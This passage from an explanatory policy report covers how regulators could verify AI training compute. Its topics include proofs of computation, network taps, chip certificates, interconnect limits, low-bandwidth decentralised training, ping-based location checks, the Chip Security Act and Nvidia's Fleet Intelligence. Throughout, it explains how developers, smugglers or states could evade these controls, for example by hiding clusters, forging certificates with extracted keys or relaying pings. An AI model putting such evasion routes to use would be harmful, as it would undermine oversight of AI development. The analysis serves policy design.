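| *VeriLoRA* | 13 billion parameters | One fine-tuning step | 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | The main calculations in a 512-token test | 131 seconds |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | A finished model's calculations, without hiding its weights | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | Five of 163 parts of a calculation on at most eight tokens | 21 minutes, after about 13 hours running the model in whole-number arithmetic |

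These times come from different machines and from proofs of different claims, so they show the scale of what is possible but not which system is best.

Song's own system also relies on samples. By default, a company can skip just under half of the promised computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6 times. Song also raises a problem with most earlier systems, which prove the computation of a whole-number copy of the model. The real model rounds its numbers differently, so its answers can differ from the copy's, and an honest company may then be unable to prove an answer it gave.

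### Monitoring devices outside the chip

A network tap is a separate device that records data passing between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues propose that taps save random samples of this traffic, including the small programs the chips receive. A guarded cluster would rerun some of the samples and compare the rest with the job the developer declared. FlexHEG is closely related, but a simpler tap would only record data and could not stop the chip.

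The amount of data makes sampling unavoidable. A tap on a server's network connection might capture about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. With eight chips per server, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fill 1,250 drives every second. Tapping the faster links inside a server would require changes to Nvidia's proprietary hardware. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the developer must also share the keys with the guarded cluster.

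Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such records that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. Baker and colleagues do not report any measured overhead for taps or any trial on a large cluster. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya proposes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres, but calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

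### A true report can leave out other chips

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and sends the regulator valid certificates for 60,000 of them. The other 40,000 could reach 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, and every certificate would still be true. Better cryptography does not help, because a proof that one calculation took place does not show what other chips were doing. Song makes a similar point about *FlashProve-Next*, whose proofs show that a company holds a valid record of a calculation but not which chip performed it.

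For chips that the regulator knows about, Baker and colleagues describe several ways to expose a missing certificate:

- Each chip could number its certificates with a protected counter. If the regulator received numbers 1, 2 and 4, it would ask for number 3.
- The regulator could compare the chip-hours in the certificates with the total that the cluster had available.
- Chips could slow down or stop unless they received a signed receipt for their recent certificates, as in offline licensing.

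A few of the developer's own chips could issue the receipts while the regulator monitored those chips' communications. The regulator would know about every receipt but could not refuse one, so the receipts would not give it an off-switch.

Comparing the chip-hours certified with the chip-hours available is only as reliable as the figures used. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips have 72 million hours available. If certificates covered 66 million, the developer might say that the chips were idle or under repair for the rest. But six million hours on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed come to about 8.5 × 10^24 operations, close to the EU's threshold of 10^25. A dishonest developer could also close the gap by declaring the same job twice or adding useless calculations to its code. Power meters would help show whether the chips had been idle.

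None of this would find a cluster that the regulator did not know about. Cloud companies' records do not solve the problem because, as Ansari notes, they exclude a developer's own machines and a customer's activity with other providers. Baker and colleagues would search for hidden clusters by checking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from the factory until their destruction. Satellite images and inspections could add evidence, but neither would easily find a well-disguised site. A violator would choose the route least likely to be discovered, so near-perfect certificates from known data centres would achieve little if hidden ones usually escaped notice.

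### Broken protected areas and the case for six layers

In 2025, researchers broke protected areas on current server hardware. An attacker who extracts the key that signs workload certificates can sign any hashes, operation counts and test results, and the regulator cannot detect the forgery from the signature. Because Nvidia's confidential mode also relies on the server's main processor, a flaw there may be enough to undermine a claim about work on the AI chip. Certificates could still help in minimally adversarial settings, or where inspectors watch the machines, but those from a rival state's chips would need supporting evidence that does not depend on the same hardware.

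Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Their paper concerns agreements between states about work that uses thousands of chips for several months. In principle, each layer could be used to check the declared work and to look for undeclared work.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Many flaws are impossible to repair after manufacture |
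| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not fit the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Chips use more power than the declared job needs, or a replay fails | Readings give only a rough measure of computation |
| Whistle-blower programmes | Employees report violations privately | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Employees give inconsistent answers | Some people lie convincingly |
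| National intelligence | Agencies recruit informants or intercept messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip is the most informative of the six because it handles the code and data directly, while the others provide only outside evidence of what happened. Baker and colleagues still would not rely on it alone. The same chip would have to run the AI work and check it, and its designers usually care more about speed and an early release than about resisting attacks by a state. One side in an agreement may also distrust the company that designed or made the chip. Similar products have a poor security record. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected areas and roots of trust. If a flaw were permanent, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. As with FlexHEG's processor, both sides could inspect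 the simpler design of a separate device and replace that device without replacing the AI chip.

Layers that depend on people, such as whistle-blower programmes and interviews, would make secret attacks on the hardware riskier, since someone has to find the flaw, open the machines or alter the design. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a large project has many potential witnesses. That number could fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues think the programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, whereas a determined state could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is complete.

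## Limits on connecting chips to each other

A regulator could also hamper large training runs without seeing any code or data, by limiting how fast chips exchange data. A group of 128 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day. On its own, the group would need more than six years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than 60 years to reach 10^26.

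### Why training needs fast links

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to split the training of a large model over many chips:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step the groups average their gradients, so that all the copies stay the same.
- Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside each layer of the model, and the chips have to combine their partial results in every layer.
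- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers. It passes its results to the chip with the next layers, and gradients travel back the other way.
- Expert parallelism suits models that process each token with only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. Different chips hold different experts and send each other data about the tokens.

NVLink carries hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server, while the network between servers carries tens. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism, which needs the most communication, inside the server. Since the chips normally finish each step together, one slow link can delay the whole cluster.

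The effect of a limit is easy to calculate for data parallelism. A model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion gradients, which take up 200 GB, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits, at 2 bytes each. Sending them once takes 4 seconds at 400 Gb/s, a common speed for a data-centre network card, but about 18.5 days at 1 Mb/s.

A developer can reduce this traffic by letting each group train alone for many steps before it shares the overall change to its copy of the model. Sharing every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. Compressing the data can reduce the traffic further. The table shows the average sending time per training step for the same model.

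| | 400 Gb/s | 500 Mb/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 4 seconds | 53 minutes | 18.5 days |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 0.008 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Exchange every 500 steps, with 100-fold compression | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 32 seconds |

One step in Meta's training of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took about six seconds. A limit of 500 Mb/s would therefore barely slow a developer who used both methods successfully, but a limit of 1 Mb/s would still slow the run several-fold.

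### How a fixed set works

RAND proposed the fixed set in 2024, and O’Gara and colleagues describe it in outline. A chip maker could build one from device keys and signature checks:

1. Before the sale, the maker chooses the chips that will form a group. It stores a signed list of the group's public keys in each chip.
2. At start-up, each chip sends a random number over its fast links to the chips at the other end.
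3. Each partner signs the number with its device key. If the signature is valid and the key is on the list, the two chips open the link.
4. Data for any other destination has to use a separate connection, which the hardware keeps slow.
5. The chips repeat the checks while they run. They disable themselves if they find altered firmware or an extra chip in the group.

The speed limit has to apply to every connection out of the group. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could send data over PCIe to the server's main processor, and from there to chips in other groups. This route is slower than NVLink, and the chipmaker could add a delay to make it less useful for training. But the chip also receives its ordinary data over PCIe, so the delay could slow permitted work too.

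Broken chips are a bigger practical problem. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3. If half of these had required a new chip, a group of 128 of Meta's 16,384 chips would have needed a replacement about once a month. The maker could include eight spares in each group, but at that rate they would run out in less than a year.

After that, the group would need a new list of members. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to update the list securely. The maker could sign a new list with a higher version number, as it does with firmware. Each chip would then have to refuse to connect to chips that still had the old list. Otherwise, an owner could falsely report a chip as broken, keep it connected to half the group through the old list, and connect its replacement to the other half. The owner could slowly enlarge the group by repeating this.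 A secure update method would also make the maker's signing key a target, because anyone who stole it could merge existing groups.

### An adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme in which the maker doesn't decide the groups in advance. Each chip has a secure identity and checks the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. A cap limits how many other chips each one may communicate with, and only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a change. The cap might be 64 chips for a hospital and 20,000 for an approved AI developer. The chips check the cap regularly and cut off connections if the regulator has lowered it.

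A cap on connections has to apply to the whole cluster, not just to each chip's direct partners. Chips can average their gradients in a ring, where each one receives partial sums from one neighbour and passes them to the next. In principle, a cap of two partners per chip would still allow a ring of 100,000 chips.

Encryption could limit how many chips an operator connects if the regulator controlled the keys. The operator would send the regulator a list of chips for a job, and the regulator would check the number against the operator's cap. It would then issue a key for that job, encrypted separately for each approved chip, so that no other chip could read the traffic. To replace a broken chip, the operator would request a new set of keys, which is much simpler than changing a group of chips fixed by the manufacturer.

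The keys would need to expire, because otherwise an owner who expected a lower cap could block the regulator's message and keep the old cluster running. An attacker might also try to forge an instruction that raises the cap. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open question whether a regulator could change such limits remotely without creating an easy way around them.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips already encrypt NVLink traffic in small groups, but a cap would also have to cover the network between servers. If the hardware cannot encrypt all this traffic, chips could challenge each other at random times to prove their identities. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to be less secure, because it does not protect data sent between checks.

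The software that operators already use to manage their clusters shows how the machines are connected, so it could be used to enforce the cap. But a dishonest operator could alter it, and it would have to work across data centres with different network layouts and equipment from different suppliers. Individual network cards and switches would be harder to alter, but they receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. If traffic is encrypted, the regulator needs to know which chips have keys, but no single device needs information about the whole network.

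### The A800, the H800 and DeepSeek-V3

The United States has tried a mild limit on link speed once. BIS's October 2022 rule covered a data-centre chip only if it met thresholds for both computing performance and link speed, which was set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They kept nearly all the AI computing power of the A100 and H100, but their NVLink speed was cut to 400 gigabytes per second, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100.

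The controls were meant to protect the US lead in technologies such as AI. The US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had called in September 2022 for "as large a lead as possible", according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. But Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 without an export licence until October 2023, when BIS dropped the link-speed criterion and brought both chips under the controls.

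According to Avraham and colleagues, the H800's slower NVLink was one reason the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism. DeepSeek used pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and limited how many servers each token's data could pass through. It also used H800s to train R1, its later reasoning model. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 3.1 percent in a day because R1 performed far better than financial analysts had expected of a Chinese company.

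DeepSeek's success shows that capable engineers can adapt a training run to moderately slower links. It also shows that companies can design around a fixed threshold, since Nvidia made chips that fell just below this one. Nobody knows how much the restriction hindered DeepSeek, because DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s for comparison.

The episode is weak evidence about the effect of a much tighter limit. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second, so it takes half a second to send 200 GB of gradients, compared with 0.2 seconds on an H100. A limit of 1 Mb/s would be 3.2 million times lower than the H800's speed. The 2022 rule also set no limit on the number of chips in a cluster, and Nvidia's reduction in NVLink speed did not slow the network cards between servers. DeepSeek could therefore connect 256 servers of eight chips each, which restricting chips to a fixed set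 would have prevented.

### Groups of 128 chips under inspection

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose adapting the fixed set to chips already in use by changing the network equipment instead of the chips. Each group of about 128 chips would keep its fast internal links. Its connection to the outside would pass through a device with a physical switch, which either limits it to 1 Mb/s or allows the normal 400 Gb/s.

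Inspectors could check the switches and cables during unannounced visits and watch them with cameras between visits, without needing to see the owner's code, data or models. They would also have to look for hidden connections. A concealed radio as fast as a 5G phone could provide about 500 Mb/s, so each group of chips might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. A data centre with 100,000 chips would have nearly 800 groups to enclose and inspect.

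Scher and Thiergart chose the limit by comparing the traffic from training a model with that from using a finished one. They based both estimates on Llama 3.1. A group of 128 chips that sends 16-bit gradients for 405 billion parameters every 6.2 seconds needs about 131 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. A group that answers users' questions only has to receive and send text, which takes at most 17 bits per token.

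| Traffic in one direction | Speed per group |
|---|---|
| Gradients after every training step | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Gradients with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Proposed limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Text for a finished model | 85 kilobytes per second |

The second row allows for developers who exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Even then, the limit would make training about 100 times slower, while text could still pass at full speed. Scher and Thiergart call the 1 Mb/s figure an illustration because they estimated the text traffic from a 16-chip system and did not know how AI companies arrange their clusters.

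They also considered pipeline parallelism, which sends the intermediate results for each token instead of gradients for the whole model. In their example, a developer claims to be running finished models on 128 groups of chips but secretly trains one very deep model across all of them. The limit would allow only 12.5 tokens per second between groups. Compressing the data 100-fold would raise the rate to 1,250 tokens per second, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1.

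At 1 Mb/s, honest owners would need 75 days to load a finished model such as Llama 3.1 onto a group. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. But a developer could also use that time to exchange gradients, since a full set for Llama 3.1 takes about 16 seconds to send at 400 Gb/s. However, each group could train alone for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the example above, so the copies might drift too far apart to combine well. A safer design would open the fast connection only for incoming data, because loading a model does not require the group to send anything large.

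The limit would also restrict harmless work that sends or receives large files, such as generating video. Because the change is in the network equipment, a government that left the agreement could quickly reverse it. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that limits on cables and equipment are quicker to introduce but depend on continued oversight of each site. They expect limits built into chips to take years to develop but last longer. Scher and Thiergart rate their own version as highly feasible within two years.

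### Training over slow links

Researchers have been trying to train models over slow connections for reasons unrelated to evading controls. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two kinds of project in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, and can connect them with fast fibre-optic cables. In decentralised training, many owners contribute chips over the internet without a central coordinator, though no project is yet fully decentralised. Decentralised projects are the better test of a tight limit because their links are slow.

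Many methods for training with little communication build on DiLoCo, in which each participant trains a copy of the model alone for many steps before sharing the result. According to Scher and Thiergart, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model with only 150 million parameters. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, the results were slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges and worse still with 500.

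The largest decentralised run by March 2026, according to its developers, produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Most participants had a server with eight B200 chips, and each round of training worked as follows:

1. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes.
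2. It calculated how much each parameter had changed. From every 4,096 changes it selected the 64 largest and rounded them to 2 bits each.
3. It kept the remainder and added most of it to the changes in the next round, so that small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.
4. It uploaded the selected changes to online storage. A checking program chose up to 20 participants' contributions.
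5. Every participant downloaded the chosen contributions and applied their average to its copy.

The compression made each upload 146 times smaller than it would have been with 32-bit numbers. Participants spent an average of 70 seconds per round on communication, so their chips were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, whose participants exchanged data every 100 steps.

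Lidin and colleagues report speeds of up to 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. By their compression figures, each upload was about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds at 110 Mb/s. Downloading 19 other contributions at 500 Mb/s would take another ten minutes. The stated speeds may be per chip rather than per server, in which case each server's link was about eight times faster.

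The finished model did about as well as two models of similar size that other developers had trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 percent for K2. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent, below Llama 2's 84.3 percent. The training data differed, so these scores do not show exactly how much the slow links affected the model's performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and the best models in 2026 are much better.

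Avraham and colleagues measured the loss of efficiency more directly. Their system, Agora, uses pipeline parallelism over the internet and compresses the data sent between stages about 100-fold. In 40 days, it trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. It processed 63 percent as many tokens as a central cluster of H100s with the same computing power would have, and the model learned almost as much from each token as a centrally trained one.

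Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a rough measure of each run's size:

| Run | Parameters | Computation | Reported loss from slow links |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Chips idle for 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Chips idle for 5.5% of the time |
| Agora's model | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 37% fewer tokens for the same computing power |

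DeepSeek-V3 took about seven times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 times as much. Covenant-72B used only about 160 B200s at a time, if each of 20 participants contributed eight. A fixed set of 128 H100s could have done the same computation in less than four months without any link to another set. Covenant-72B therefore shows that training over the internet can work well, but not that anyone can combine the hundreds of sets needed for a frontier model.

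Larger models could make slow links less of an obstacle in one respect. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites evidence that pipeline parallelism needs less communication relative to computation as models grow. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the amount of data passed between chips but requires about four times as much computation for the matrix multiplications, so the chips have about twice as long to send each unit of data.

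Other researchers are trying to remove most of the communication between layers. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give each block of layers its own training goal, so a machine can train one block without waiting for signals from the others. Their model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one on a small text-prediction task, but they have not shown that the method works for large language models.

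### Whether a limit could still work

Supporters of controls on chips reply that training over slow links doesn't reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues conclude that export controls remain relevant, because they expect the largest companies, which own far more chips and can adopt any useful new method, to keep their lead. They also suggest that regulators consider controls on the networking equipment inside servers. The argument about chip numbers is a good defence of limiting supply, but it doesn't help a regulator who relies on a fixed set to control which chips can work together after the sale.

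A better defence of the fixed set is that regulators could choose a limit far below the speeds in these trials. At 1 Mb/s, a participant in the Covenant-72B run would have needed 4.4 hours to upload the results of 20 minutes' work, so the run would have taken at least 14 times as long. Scher and Thiergart also allowed for better methods that would send 10,000 times less data than sending 16-bit gradients after every step. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run sent about 2,200 times less, which is still within that allowance.

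That margin could disappear quickly. If the participants had been able to train for 500 steps between exchanges, each round of training would have taken 5.6 hours, and a 4.4-hour upload would have less than doubled the length of the run. No published run of this size seems to have worked with exchanges that rare. Scher and Thiergart accept that regulators might have to lower the limit as methods improve, but they doubt that training traffic will ever shrink to the size of ordinary text. The limit could be lowered with an adjustable cap or a new network device, but not if it were built into the chip at the factory.

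Changes in how developers train models may matter more than better compression. In reinforcement learning, for example, each group of chips could send the model's attempts at a task as text without exceeding the limit. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that interconnect limits might do little if producing such data became the largest part of training. The groups would still need regular copies of the improved model, each of which would take weeks to send at 1 Mb/s. But if regulators allowed fast loading every 48 hours, no group's copy would be more than about two days old.

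An owner could also split a training run between data centres that each appear to comply. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that a developer could lengthen or vary the interval to hide these exchanges. For these reasons, Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend using fixed sets of chips only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to have less effect on licensing and location checks, which apply to each chip regardless of how it exchanges data with others.

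## Location checks in US law and in Nvidia's software

A location check is meant to confirm that a chip is still in the country its maker exported it to. It reveals nothing about how the chip is used, but it is the mechanism closest to becoming US law. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had reportedly agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which calls for such checks, in the annual defence bill. Nvidia had just announced that it would require some foreign customers to install its own tracking software.

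### Evidence of smuggling

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists several press reports of chip smuggling. The New York Times reported that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, and the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that smuggled chips usually enter a third country such as Malaysia legally. A shell company or distributor there relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

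In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These figures come from charges and press investigations, and none is a reliable total.

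Nvidia has changed its position on whether its AI chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026 the company called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to the news site Infobae. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*).

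Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports. Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025 after it had trouble inspecting some shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules.

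### How a reply's delay limits a chip's distance

GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and an owner could easily fake them. Supporters of location checks instead propose measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back.
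3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than vt/2. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km.

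Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so an owner with a chain of radio towers could answer in the same time from almost 1,500 km away. A cautious regulator would use the larger distance.

| Round trip | Maximum distance by fibre | Maximum distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km | 48 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

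Indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time a chip needs to produce a signature all make the chip seem farther away than it is. If signing took 4 milliseconds, a chip on a straight fibre would have to be within 600 km of the server to answer in 10 milliseconds. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, which removes most of the effect of congestion but not the other delays.

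A precision of 1,000 km is enough for some countries but not others. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so if a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in China, even if the signal travels by radio. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to reply to a local server in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

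Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Act, describes a version with a dozen or more servers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to the first row of the table and requires a server close to the data centre. That accuracy would identify the country in most cases, but not the building.

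### What a delay check can miss

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. However, an owner who extracted a chip's device key could use an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip running in China. A register of chips would not reveal this, because each identity would still appear only once. But the owner would have to extract a separate key from every chip they moved.

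A smuggler can also disconnect the chips so they stop responding. The check then shows that the chips are missing, but not where they are. A broken chip or a failed network connection looks the same at first, so the regulator needs a deadline after which the owner must explain why the chips stopped responding or admit an inspector.

Delay checks are harder to use in isolated data centres because, unlike licences, they need a live connection. The data centres' owners would have to open a connection for the checks or accept inspections instead.

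Frequent checks would still have made the Malaysian smuggling scheme described by CNAS much harder. With daily checks, all 2,400 chips would have stopped responding within a day of leaving the data centre, so their absence could have been noticed then rather than at the next inspection, if there was one.

Some ways around the export controls do not require moving a tracked chip. A Chinese company can rent chips that stay in Malaysia, which is why BIS wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A check built into Nvidia's products would not have affected those chips.

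### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Cotton's version would have given companies six months from enactment to put a "location verification mechanism" on chips under export control (MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*). Exporters would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips. The Commerce and Defense Departments would have studied other security mechanisms and decided each year for three years whether to require any.

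A draft from July 2025 gave exporters more ways to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three examples and lets the Secretary of Commerce approve others:

- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips
- "ping-based" checks, in which chips answer a trusted landmark server

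Under this draft, an exporter could comply by sending inspectors instead of changing its chips. The Act might therefore produce no hardware-enabled mechanism unless BIS required pings or exporters found them cheaper than inspections.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which lists no later vote on the House bill. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. By 11 November the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Support grew that month after reports of Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive, which led to his brief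 resignation.

The House and Senate still had to agree on a single text. On 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last leader to approve including the three measures, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources, unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, expected leaders to release the final text within days. The Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the final text and the president had to sign it.

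Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century, but it can still drop a measure from the bill late in the process. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove the Gain AI Act, which would have let American buyers order AI chips before Chinese ones.

Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act is set to make the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The reference to inventories suggests that the final version, like the July 2025 draft, would not require every chip to answer pings.

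### A chip that keeps working in China

The Act would provide for locating chips but not for disabling them, so an H100 that a check placed in Shenzhen would keep running. US officials could not seize it there, but they could refuse the buyer further export licences or prosecute anyone within reach of US courts.

The benefit would therefore come mainly from stopping later shipments. Suppose a smuggler planned to buy 2,400 chips in six batches of 400. If the first batch disappeared and the exporter stopped selling to him, he would not get the other 2,000. If he bought all 2,400 at once, the check would reveal the smuggling too late to keep any of them out of China. He could also place the next order through a new shell company, so exporters would still have to investigate their customers.

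Offline licensing would act on the stolen chips themselves, but only with a block the owner could not remove. A location check needs only a genuine signature and a clock, and Nvidia's newer chips can already produce the signature.

### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2025 the association and other industry groups had asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

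The objection has some force against delay checks but does not apply to inspections, which exporters and officials already carry out. Engineers have demonstrated delay checks on H100s with servers from Google's cloud service, according to Transformer, but a demonstration with cooperative owners does not show how a worldwide system would perform against smugglers.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, said in November that Nvidia had privately taken a different view from the association. He said Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account to MIT Technology Review, which interviewed him. The account is plausible because Nvidia's public documents describe the necessary keys and signatures, but Foster wants the Act to pass.

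Chip makers could not meet the original bill's six-month deadline if they had to redesign their hardware, since major changes typically take two to three years. Supporters argue that a firmware update would be enough, and Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the update could take as little as six months and cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting space on existing cloud servers could reduce that cost.

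In September 2026 CSET concluded that pings were the cheapest of the options in the Act, according to Infobae's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. MIT Technology Review also describes them as the hardest option to evade. The cost finding fits the IAPS estimates, because one landmark server can check thousands of chips a day, while an inspector has to travel to each data centre. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive.

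The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten additional employees at BIS. It also finds that the mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law. This excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because federal law does not count conditions for obtaining an export licence as a mandate. The estimate therefore does not settle the industry's complaint, since it gives no figure for what chip makers would spend on location checks.

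### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, later known as Fleet Intelligence. It presented the service as a way for data-centre operators to find overheating, faulty or idle chips. A small program on each server would send readings to Nvidia's cloud service but could not change the chips' settings. According to Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the service could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

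The full release came in May 2026. According to NVIDIA, the service is free and works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can use attestation to check each chip's identity and firmware once a day or on request. It doesn't offer attestation for Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, so their reports rely on software that the owner controls, even though the H100's hardware can sign reports.

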